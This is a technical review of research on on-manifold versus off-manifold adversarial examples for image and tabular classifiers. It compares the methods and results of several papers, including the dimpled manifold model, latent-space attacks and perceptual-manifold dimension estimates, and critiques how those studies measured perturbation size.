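Stutz and colleagues conclude from their experiments that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". They argue that an on-manifold adversarial example has non-zero probability under the data distribution, so it is an ordinary mistake that the test set did not include. This is true of each individual example, but test error and on-manifold robustness are different quantities, like the standard and in-manifold risks of Zhang and colleagues. Test error counts the inputs that the model gets wrong, while on-manifold risk also counts inputs for which the model gets some allowed nearby point on the manifold wrong.

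If the model makes no errors on the manifold, its test error and on-manifold adversarial risk are both zero. Otherwise the on-manifold risk is at least as large as the test error. It can be far larger, because every input within the allowed perturbation distance of even a small region of errors counts toward the risk.

The gap between on-manifold adversarial error and test error differs greatly between datasets. On Squiggles, the latent attack raised the error rate about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%. On the spheres, the network's error rate was too low to measure in 20 million samples. Yet the distances to the nearest error clustered around their average of 0.18, so an attacker who can move that far along the sphere succeeds from roughly half of all points, a rate millions of times the test error.

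Dimension accounts for much of this. As in the earlier example of dips in a decision boundary, if an error region is round and an attacker can move a point by up to the region's radius, the starting points from which the attack succeeds fill 2^k times the region's volume, where k is the dimension of the manifold. This factor is 64 for FONTS, which has six dimensions. On a 499-dimensional sphere, the factor is so large that only the size of the sphere limits the volume of these starting points. Test error and on-manifold robustness should therefore be closely related on FONTS, but they need not be for data with many more dimensions.

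The correlation on FONTS also has an obvious common cause, because Stutz and colleagues changed both test error and on-manifold robustness by changing the number of training images. It does not show that anything that lowers test error will also make a model robust on the manifold. On the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues saw the average loss fall and the worst loss rise when they continued training from a perfect solution. There is better evidence that robustness on the manifold lowers test error, since training on latent attacks reduced test error when the attacks used the true manifold.

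### From generated images to photographs

A formula generated the manifold in all three datasets, so it is known exactly. For a photograph, it is unclear what counts as leaving the manifold. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses distort images and compression leaves artefacts, so a slightly corrupted photograph may well be natural. Cameras also add noise, which the drawings in Squiggles don't have. A set of photographs may therefore already be a little thick in every direction, as in the later theory of Haldar and colleagues.

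A second difference is that the curves have unambiguous labels. Every curve either crosses itself or does not, but an ImageNet photograph can show both a dog and a pile of cherries. Kindermans and Staats also note that Gilmer and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues assumed separate manifolds for the classes, although a handwritten 1 and 7 can look the same. Where classes meet, a latent attack can change the true label, and no program can recompute that label for a photograph.

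The generated datasets also can't be used to estimate what share of errors on photographs is on-manifold. The attack on the spheres was designed to find only on-manifold errors, and on Squiggles such errors were a small part of the problem. A perturbation of a point on a 500-dimensional sphere has no visible counterpart, so nobody can say whether a distance of 0.18 would correspond to a subtle or an obvious change in a picture.

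Noise training has been much less effective on real images. Kindermans and Staats cite a 2019 study by Gilmer and colleagues in which networks trained with noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remained vulnerable on a large fraction of images. They predict that even with more images and cleaner labels, ImageNet would still have adversarial examples and noise training would be only somewhat more effective.

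## Experiments that estimate the manifold of real data

No formula describes the manifold of real images, so anyone who wants to attack a classifier along it must first approximate it. Two groups did so and reached opposite conclusions. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, concluded that the perturbations that fool trained networks are mainly off-manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. The groups approximated the manifold differently and used different measures of how far an attack may go.

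### Neighbouring examples

If examples are dense, a small patch of the manifold is almost flat, and a flat surface through an image's nearest neighbours approximates it. Stutz and colleagues used 50 neighbours in this way. Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, search among weighted averages of a few real examples z₁, …, z_p:

x̃ = γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γ_p z_p

The weights γ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The attack takes gradient steps on the weights to raise a loss, and after each step projects them back to values that meet these conditions. This loss measures how badly a network preserves the distances between examples, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean a wrong label.

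A straight line between two points of a curved manifold leaves the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two points 60° apart lies 0.13 inside the circle. The average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. This error shrinks as the points get closer together, but on a 20-dimensional manifold, nearest neighbours are far apart even with tens of thousands of examples.

### Principal components

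Xiao and colleagues approximated the manifold of each class with a flat subspace spanned by the leading principal components of that class's training images. Their attack adds a combination of these components to the original image, using PGD to search for the combination with the highest loss.

The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the L2 length of the perturbation equals the L2 length of its coefficient vector. The radius ε therefore has the same meaning as in an ordinary L2 ball attack. The method has no reconstruction error because it starts from the original image.

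A flat subspace is a crude model of a curved manifold. The smallest subspace that Xiao and colleagues used to test a network had 500 dimensions. If CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of about 20, at least 480 of those directions are normal to the manifold at any given image. An attack along the top eigenvectors is therefore on-manifold only in the sense that Haldar and colleagues later used, which is that it follows directions in which the data vary a lot.

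### Autoencoders and conditional generators

An autoencoder can follow a curved manifold. Its encoder compresses an image x to a short code c, and its decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x′. Shamir and colleagues estimated the tangent directions at each image as follows:

1. Compute the code c and the reconstruction x′.
2. Increase one number in the code by a small amount, decode the result, and record how the image changed.
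3. Repeat this for every number in the code. The recorded changes span the estimated tangent space.
4. Project the attack's gradient, or a finished perturbation, onto this space or onto the directions perpendicular to it.

This gives the tangent space at x′, but the attack starts from x, and on a strongly curved manifold the tangent directions at x′ could be quite different from those near x. In the later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions, whereas an ordinary ball attack needed a perturbation of only 0.3 to change the label. They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would correspond to a distance of only about 0.55. The two distances don't agree, but both exceed 0.3.

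A latent attack stays on the generator's surface instead of using a flat approximation to it. Xiao and colleagues started each attack from the test image's latent code. They used conditional generators, which also take the class label as input, so that the output would stay in the same class.

For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that also learns a probability distribution over codes. They acknowledge that it was not good enough because small changes to the code gave blurred images, so they kept η at 0.1. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones without any attack. They don't report accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions, so it is unclear how many errors the blur alone caused.

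A perturbation along the manifold can also change the true label. In one example from Shamir and colleagues, an on-manifold attack added a circle to the top of a handwritten 7, and the network then classified it as a 9. They note that the result looks like a 9 to people too. It is not an adversarial example under Stutz and colleagues' definition, because the new classification is correct.

### Diffusion models

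Diffusion models generate sharper images than most variational autoencoders. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. An attacker can steer this process by adding a small change at each step that makes a classifier more likely to choose the wrong class. (Diffusion models also serve as a defence, which removes perturbations before classification.)

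*NatADiff* (2025) steers generation towards the region where two classes meet. It uses the gradients of one classifier, a ResNet-50, and tests the generated images on other convolutional networks and on transformers. For 12 pairs of classes, *NatADiff* also compares the adversarial images with images of the true and target classes. In two kinds of plot, the adversarial images formed clusters between the two classes.

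*NatADiff* attributes the attack's success to contextual cues, such as backgrounds typical of the target class, which become more common near a classifier's decision boundary. A classifier misled by the background is making a real error, one that could also occur on natural photographs. But the true label is least certain in the region between two classes, so some of the images may really have changed class. This kind of attack generates a new image instead of altering a given one, so its success rate can't be compared with robust accuracy at any radius ε.

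### Known constraints in tabular data

For tabular data, experts can sometimes state part of the manifold as explicit rules. For example, the debt-to-income ratio in a loan application must match the debt and the income. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty et al., 2025) writes such rules as inequalities g(x) ≤ b and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer without breaking any of them.

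The CAPx algorithm starts with the squared length of the perturbation and adds a penalty for each broken rule and another if the perturbation fails to change the answer. It alternates between improving the perturbation and raising the penalties on conditions that the perturbation still violates. An attack counts as successful only if the altered record is misclassified and obeys every rule.

Nishad and colleagues compared CAPx with MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that also enforces the rules, and with PGD, which does not. All three could use perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.4.

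| Dataset | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications (LCLD) | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic (IDS) | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% |
| Medical devices (IoMT) | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% |

The success rates are lower bounds. MoEvA2 reached 69.4% on the loan data with a larger search, and CAPx reached 56.6% with more steps.

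On three of the five datasets, at least 80% of the records had an adversarial example within the same radius that obeyed the rules, and PGD usually missed it. Low scores from an attack that leaves the manifold, such as PGD, are therefore no evidence that a classifier is robust on the manifold.

Nishad and colleagues had no list of rules for the two water systems, so they learned a rule from the data. They looked for a vector c such that c·x is close to zero for every normal record x, as 0.4 × income − tax was in the bank example of Anders and colleagues. On test data from the water treatment plant, c·x averaged 0.0098 for normal records and 0.1687 for anomalous ones, so c captures something about normal operation. The attack then had to keep c·x less than one standard deviation above the mean for normal records.

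This describes the manifold only loosely. If the products are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of real normal records exceed the limit. A single vector also restricts only one direction. Suppose c is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ and b₂, along which normal records don't vary. Adding b₁ − b₂ to a record x leaves c·x unchanged but moves the record off the manifold along both b₁ and b₂. The results for the water systems may therefore include many off-manifold perturbations.

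### Latent attacks and ball attacks on the same networks

In a 2025 paper in *Pattern Recognition*, Xiao and colleagues trained image classifiers in four ways: on unaltered images, with a ball attack, with a latent attack, and with both attacks. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered images and under each attack.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Ball attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
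| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| | Ball attack | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| | Latent attack | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| | Ball attack | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| | Latent attack | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
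| | Ball attack | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| | Latent attack | 45.21% | 1.21% | 10.75% |
| | Both | 48.34% | 25.55% | 10.12% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| | Ball attack | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| | Latent attack | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| | Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training with either the ball attack or the latent attack gave little or no protection against the other. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the ball attack kept 50.18% accuracy under that attack but only 8.51% under the latent attack. Training with both gave nearly the same protection against each attack as training with that attack alone, except on ImageNet, where accuracy under the latent attack was seven points lower than with latent training alone.

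The table supports the claim that on-manifold attacks are stronger less strongly. On ordinarily trained networks, the latent attack did more damage than the ball attack only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two datasets for which Xiao and colleagues describe the generator as inadequate. The difference on CIFAR-10 was only two percentage points, and the ball attack used only ten PGD steps. Salvatore and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 0% robust accuracy at the same radius, 8/255, under a stronger group of attacks, so a better ball attack could well have done more damage than the latent attack.

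Against networks trained with a ball attack, the latent attack was far stronger on every dataset, but its images did not have to stay within the ball. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel to withstand larger ones.

The quality of the generator also seems to have affected training. Stutz and colleagues found that training on latent attacks reduces test error when the attacks use the true manifold. On CIFAR-10, latent training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points. On ImageNet, with StyleGAN, a much more powerful generator, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

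### Attacks along the eigenvectors

Attacks restricted to eigenvectors avoid the problem of unequal distances. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack restricted to the top 500 eigenvectors, along which images vary a lot, reduced accuracy to 12%. An attack restricted to the bottom 500, along which images hardly vary, reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted L2 attack reduced it to 5.27%. With the same number of directions available, the attack along high-variance directions was therefore somewhat more damaging than the one along low-variance directions.

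Both restricted attacks were strong, which is less surprising than it may seem. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD in randomly chosen subspaces on 10,000 ImageNet images. Under the L2 norm, success depended almost entirely on

ε · √(k/n)

where k is the dimension of the subspace and n the number of input coordinates. This agrees with the result of Fawzi and colleagues that an attacker confined to a random subspace needs a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long.

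An attack restricted to a random 500-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space would be about as strong as an unrestricted attack with 40% of the radius. Xiao and colleagues did not test random subspaces of this size, which would show whether attacks along the top eigenvectors are unusually damaging or those along the bottom ones unusually harmless.

Their preprint also contradicts itself about the network trained with a ball attack. It reports 58.74% accuracy against attacks along the bottom 1,000 eigenvectors and 66.43% against attacks along the top 1,000, which would make the bottom eigenvectors more damaging, but it concludes the opposite. The two numbers are probably swapped. The reported accuracy under an unrestricted attack, 73.22%, is higher than both, although that attack can use every perturbation available to the restricted ones, so either the radii differed or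 one of the figures is wrong. The accuracies on unaltered images, 92.14% for ordinary training and 95.71% for adversarial training, also look reversed, because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy. The results for the ordinarily trained network don't have these problems, but those for the adversarially trained network don't support any firm conclusion.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on attacks restricted to eigenvectors. Restricting attacks to the top 100 gave the highest accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, 96.17%, but they found no gain in robustness over ordinary adversarial training.

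### A Gaussian model of the two attacks

To explain why adversarial training might neglect the manifold, Xiao and colleagues analysed data in which each class follows a normal distribution. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a point is under its class. Moving a distance t from the class mean in a direction with variance λ adds

t² / (2λ)

to the loss. A step of 0.5 adds 0.125 if the variance is 1, and 12.5 if the variance is 0.01. An attack that may go in any direction therefore prefers those with low variance, and as λ approaches zero the added loss grows without limit.

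Adversarial training responds by fitting a distribution with larger variances. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a slightly modified version of the problem, it multiplies each variance λ by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where L is a number that falls as the attack radius grows. At L = 4, a variance of 1 grows by a factor of about 1.5 and a variance of 0.01 by a factor of about 31. Training with a latent attack enlarges the high variances instead. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues observed the same pattern in the adversarial images themselves: those from ball attacks had larger variances along the bottom eigenvectors, and those from latent attacks had larger variances along the top ones.

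The loss in this model does not measure whether the classifier is wrong. If the class means are the same in some low-variance direction and the directions vary independently, the classifier gives that direction a weight of zero. Moving a point along it makes the point very improbable but never changes the label the classifier assigns. The theory explains which directions an attack on a density model would move a point in, and it applies to a trained classifier only if the classifier is sensitive to the same directions.

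### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues illustrate the dimpled manifold model with a flat sheet of images at mid-height in a three-dimensional cube, where clusters from two classes are spread over the sheet. In this model, the decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, with shallow bumps, called dimples, that take it slightly below the clusters of one class and slightly above those of the other. A short vertical step therefore takes any image across the boundary. If the boundary were instead a vertical wall between the clusters, as one might expect, an adversarial example would have to move sideways towards the other class.

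Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. The decision boundary starts in a random position, and wherever it is far above or below the data manifold, some examples are on the wrong side. Each training step pushes the boundary towards those examples, so it soon "clings" to the manifold. In the second, slower phase, called dimpling, the boundary bends around individual clusters. This is easier when the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because even a shallow dimple then gives a confident answer.

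Under the model, adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise because the shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the image manifold, not towards images of the other class. Adversarial training with a ball attack deepens the dimples in this picture. As the boundary moves further away in the normal directions, the shortest route across it has a larger tangent part, which would explain why perturbations of robust networks resemble the target class.

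In the later version, Shamir and colleagues trained small networks on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three, where both phases are directly visible. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. The result agrees with the model, but it does not show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold between the images. Any network whose output becomes steeper early in training could produce the same curve.

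### The size of on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations

Shamir and colleagues tested the model on real images by splitting perturbations found by an L2 ball attack into a tangent and a normal part. They also ran PGD with every gradient step restricted to either the tangent or the normal part.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent directions / input coordinates | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
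| Total length ÷ tangent length, random vector | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Total length ÷ tangent length, ball attack | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of the score change due to the tangent part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Average length, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Average length, normal directions only | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Average length, tangent directions only | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

Attacks restricted to normal directions had to be barely longer than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to tangent directions had to be about four to six times as long. For these networks and estimated manifolds, the nearest error under the L2 norm was almost always off the manifold.

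For a linear classifier with weights w, the ratio |w| / |w_tangent| determines all of the rows, so they are not independent evidence. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 5.59, so an attack along the manifold should need a perturbation 5.59 times as long, and the measured value is 6.2. The tangent part should account for 1/5.59², or 3.2%, of the change in the score, and the measured value is 4%. Predictions and measurements agree about as well for the other two datasets.

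The paper's own comparison with a random vector weakens its conclusion. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack pointed off the manifold about as much as a random direction would. On MNIST, it pointed off the manifold less than a random direction would. The 16 tangent directions made up 2% of all directions but contained about 7% of the perturbation's squared length. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because even a linear classifier can do well on MNIST. A network that ignored the normal directions would have a ratio of 1, so all three networks clearly responded to them. But the measurements give little support to the stronger claim that training makes a network especially steep in those directions.

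Poor tangent estimates would also give ratios close to those of a random vector. An estimated tangent space unrelated to the real one would behave like a random subspace, so the result of Godfrey and colleagues would apply. The estimates do contain some information, since the tangent parts of the perturbations were meaningful to people. In one case, the tangent part of an attack that turned a plane into a ship coloured the grass blue, like the sea.

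The first version of the paper has stronger evidence from artificial data, where the tangent directions are known exactly. It maps codes of 128 numbers, divided into two classes by a flat boundary, into 3,072 dimensions. The ratio was 32.8 when the mapping used trigonometric functions and 18.1 when it used polynomials, both far above the 4.9 for a random vector. With a linear mapping the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely on the manifold.

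The linear result is surprising because Melamed and colleagues later proved that random starting weights leave a slope in normal directions even when the data lie in a flat subspace. Small starting weights, L2 regularisation or strong growth in the trained weights could each explain the difference. Still, a manifold's low dimension does not by itself push attacks in normal directions, and in these experiments its curvature mattered too.

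Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, criticized the model in a video of over an hour in June 2021. According to the video's Let's Play Index entry, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, he disagreed with the paper, proposed an alternative called the "stretchy feature model" and published code for a replication. The later version of the paper does not cite the video, but it moves the measurements on real images to an appendix, drops the table for artificial data and makes the two phases of training its main claim.

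### Why a latent radius and a pixel radius are not comparable

Xiao and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and η = 1 on MNIST, and ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) and η = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. ε and η have no common unit, because how much a change in the code alters the pixels depends on the generator.

The linear generator in Xiao and colleagues' theory makes the conversion explicit. A step of length η along one axis of the latent space moves the image by

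η · √(λ − σ²)

where λ is the variance of the data in the corresponding direction and σ² is the average variance in the directions that the generator leaves out. If σ² is close to zero, a direction with variance 25 gives a movement of 5η, and one with variance 0.01 gives a movement of 0.1η. The same latent radius thus allows 50 times as much change in one direction as in the other. In a nonlinear generator, the conversion also varies from image to image.

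Reconstruction also moves the image, by a distance that does not depend on η. By the triangle inequality, an attacked image can be as far from the original as this distance plus the distance the attack moves it. Every point in the standard CIFAR-10 ball is within 1.74 of its centre in L2 distance. If an autoencoder's reconstructions are 7.88 away, the larger of Shamir and colleagues' two figures, they are outside the ball even when η is zero. Xiao and colleagues added the eigenvector attacks because, as they acknowledge, their latent examples are not close to the original images.

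Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from differences in perturbation size. Shamir and colleagues measured L2 distance in pixels and found that the shortest successful perturbations were mostly normal to the manifold. The latent attacks of Xiao and colleagues made much larger pixel changes, so their frequent success is expected and consistent with that finding.

The eigenvector attacks do use comparable distances, but they test something different because they compare equal numbers of high-variance and low-variance directions. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the off-manifold attack could use 2,944 directions and the on-manifold attack only 128. Even if a high-variance direction is more damaging than a low-variance one, the normal directions can be more damaging in total because there are so many more of them.

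### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would measure each on-manifold example's pixel distance from its original image, using the same norm as the ball attack, and plot accuracy against that distance for both attacks. Better still, the on-manifold attack could search only generator outputs inside the ball, as Nishad and colleagues did with their rules for tabular data. If the generator can't produce any image inside the ball, researchers should report that the comparison is impossible at that radius.

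Experiments should also report accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions, because errors at η = 0 come from the generator, not the attack. Attacks restricted to a subspace should be compared with attacks restricted to a random subspace of the same dimension. The latent attack and the ball attack should both have enough steps and restarts that adding more would not lower accuracy further, since a weak ball attack makes the latent attack look strong.

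Finally, experiments should have people label a sample of the perturbed images. Human labels matter more for on-manifold attacks than for ball attacks at the usual radii on photographs, because moving along the manifold can turn an image into a real member of another class. In Shamir and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the average on-manifold perturbation had a length of 3.68, more than the distance of 2.83 between Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9. Neither Shamir and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues collected human labels, so some of the on-manifold errors they counted may have been correct answers.

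## Measurements of trained classifiers and of what their perturbations contain

On-manifold attacks depend on an estimate of the manifold, and poor estimates weakened several of the experiments on real images. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying the trained classifier and its errors directly. Some have measured how much of the input space a network assigns to each class and in which directions its output changes most. Others have tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images. If the perturbations lie only in directions in which the data never vary, they should not contain such patterns.

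### The set of inputs that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images to which a network gives more than 90% probability for some class. They call it the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. The set for "cat" may include many images in which no person would see a cat. To draw samples from it, they proceed as follows:

1. Start from pure noise, with every colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
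2. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class.
3. If a value has left the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 90%.

They collected a million samples and estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on that principal component analysis finds along D perpendicular directions:

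participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. If only two directions vary, with variances 100 and 1, the ratio is 1.02, so directions with relatively little variance add little to it.

The other estimate uses each sample's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the share of samples for which r₂/r₁ exceeds a number μ is μ^(−d). On a curve, where d = 1, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the samples, while in 20 dimensions this is true of about one sample in a million. As with other estimators of this kind, large estimates are lower bounds on the dimension.

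| Set of images | Input coordinates | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
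| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the set contained all images whose similarity to a given text was at least 0.6. This is a strict threshold, since real photographs typically reach about 0.3 for a short description and white noise reaches 0.25. A string of random letters gave a set of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom" did, and samples from both sets looked like noise.

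Strictly speaking, all the networks' sets have the full dimension of the input space. A network's output changes continuously, so if one image gets a probability above 90%, every image in some small ball around it does too. The estimates therefore measure how widely and evenly the samples spread, not the intrinsic dimension of a data manifold.

### An ellipsoid model of distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set must pass close to almost any image, so a small perturbation can reach it. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the set is a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional space of images.

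The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, a random image is therefore at a squared distance of (D − d)/6 from it. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers roughly the first R of this distance, where R is the root mean square of its radii. Together,

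distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

For D = 3,072 and a small d, the squared distance is close to 3072/6 = 512, the same as between two random images. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, it fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to 3,072. (At d = 3,072 the formula itself gives only about 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. A calculation that keeps the unequal radii gives about 52.)

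The distance falls in the simulations because the ellipsoid is long in each added direction. A high dimension alone isn't enough to bring the set close in this model. If R is near zero, the two terms add up to D/6 for any d, so a tiny ellipsoid is equally far away in any dimension. A squared distance of 50 is also far outside the usual ball, whose corners are at a squared L2 distance of only about 3 from its centre.

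### The comparison of eighteen networks

The ellipsoid model suggests that robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that are further from a typical image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. As robust accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from a noise image to the sample reached from it rose from nearly zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

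Some samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced visible deer, dogs and horses, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140 for these classes. A standard network produced only noise under the same procedure.

These results are only correlations, since nobody trained a network specifically to shrink its set and then tested whether it had become more robust. Adversarial training could produce robustness and a smaller set as separate effects. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as in a network with no robustness, although its lowest ratio, for dogs, was 1,397. Robustness can therefore increase greatly while the dimension of some classes falls only modestly.

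The 90% threshold also excludes typical photographs for robust networks but includes them for standard ones, because on photographs they label correctly, robust networks typically give a probability of 60% to 70% and standard networks often give 95% or more. Dividing all of a network's class scores by the same number greater than 1 would lower its confidence and shrink the set without changing its predicted labels or true robust accuracy. Some of the difference in dimension may therefore reflect confidence rather than robustness. Setting a separate threshold for each network, based on its usual confidence on photographs, would make the comparison fairer.

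### Whether starting from noise biases the estimate

The samples from a standard network are barely altered noise, so their participation ratio should be close to that of noise. With N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the expected ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

For a million samples, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10-sized images and about 130,800 for ImageNet-sized images. The reported values for standard networks are about 3,060 and just over 130,000, so the starting noise alone would have given nearly the same values.

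The high dimension estimate is somewhat informative, because a network could have required large changes before it became confident, as the robust networks did. It shows that a short step takes almost any noise image into the set for any of the ten classes, but the distance measurement already shows this. The method also partly produces the correlation between dimension and distance, since an optimiser that hardly moves the noise gives both a short distance and a high participation ratio.

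The same caveat applies to a comparison with photographs. Photographs have most of their power in coarse patterns, while samples from standard networks have the flat spectrum of white noise. The images from which the sampling starts also have a flat spectrum, so the samples' flat spectrum may come from them rather than from the networks.

The earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) started from a training image of a different class instead of noise, and searched a random flat section of the input space through that image. Two flat surfaces in a D-dimensional space usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. For instance, a line and a plane usually meet in three-dimensional space, but two lines usually don't. The estimated dimension of the set of target-class images is therefore D − s, where s is the smallest section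 dimension at which the search finds such images. On CIFAR-10, this estimate was more than 3,000 for every class, so the high values are not only a result of starting from noise.

However, the search could move any distance within the section, so it does not measure how much of the set lies inside a small ball. Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relation to robustness, with higher-dimensional sets occurring in networks that were more robust to random pixel noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. More training data raised the dimension. Averaging several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

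Fort and Ganguli co-wrote both papers. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns random corruption and the other adversarial perturbations, and the estimates differ. But they count against a general rule that a lower dimension makes a network more robust.

Standard networks give confident labels to noise, far from any data. This finding is useful for the off-manifold account because it confirms that training leaves much of the input space unconstrained. To learn how a network behaves within a small distance of a photograph, one has to look at its gradient there.

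### Off-manifold robustness and the direction of the gradient

Srinivas and Bordt proved that, for very small random perturbations, a network is relatively robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. Let g be the gradient of one output f at a data point x, with a tangent part and a normal part g_n. For a small perturbation u, the first term of the Taylor expansion gives

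f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ g·u

If the coordinates of u are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the average of (g·u)² is σ²|g|², because the cross terms average to zero. Now remove the tangent part of u, which leaves a normal perturbation u_n. Since g·u_n = g_n·u, the average squared change is now σ²|g_n|². Dividing one average by the other gives

average squared change from u_n / average squared change from u = |g_n|² / |g|²

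The left side is small if the network is robust off the manifold relative to its overall robustness. The right side is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. The equality is exact in the limit of small σ. For larger perturbations, the curvature of the manifold and of the function also matters.

The theorem gives a precise meaning to the observation that the gradients of robust networks often look like parts of the pictured object, while those of standard networks look like noise. It does not give robust accuracy, because it concerns random perturbations.

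### The data manifold and the signal manifold

Replacing one natural background with another in a photograph of a cat moves the image along the data manifold, but a good classifier should ignore the change. Srinivas and Bordt therefore divide an image into a signal, which contains information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. They argue that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie along the signal manifold, which contains only the signal parts of images.

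Their argument starts from a formula for the classifier that outputs the true class probabilities:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The distractor has the same distribution in every class, so it contributes the same vector to every gradient on the right. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so the sum removes this vector exactly once, which cancels the distractor's contribution.

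The distributions must extend slightly beyond the manifold for the gradients to be defined. The proof also assumes that every class gradient is tangent to one common data manifold. This assumption fails when each class has its own manifold and the manifolds face each other. On the concentric circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, for example, the gradient of any good classifier must be normal to both circles.

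Srinivas and Bordt tested the distinction on images of an MNIST digit with the letter A above or below it as a distractor. A standard network was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training with a ball attack increased the difference considerably.

The division into signal and distractor does not work for every dataset. If some classes come with typical backgrounds, such as photographs of deep space, the background is informative.

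### Three regimes of robustness

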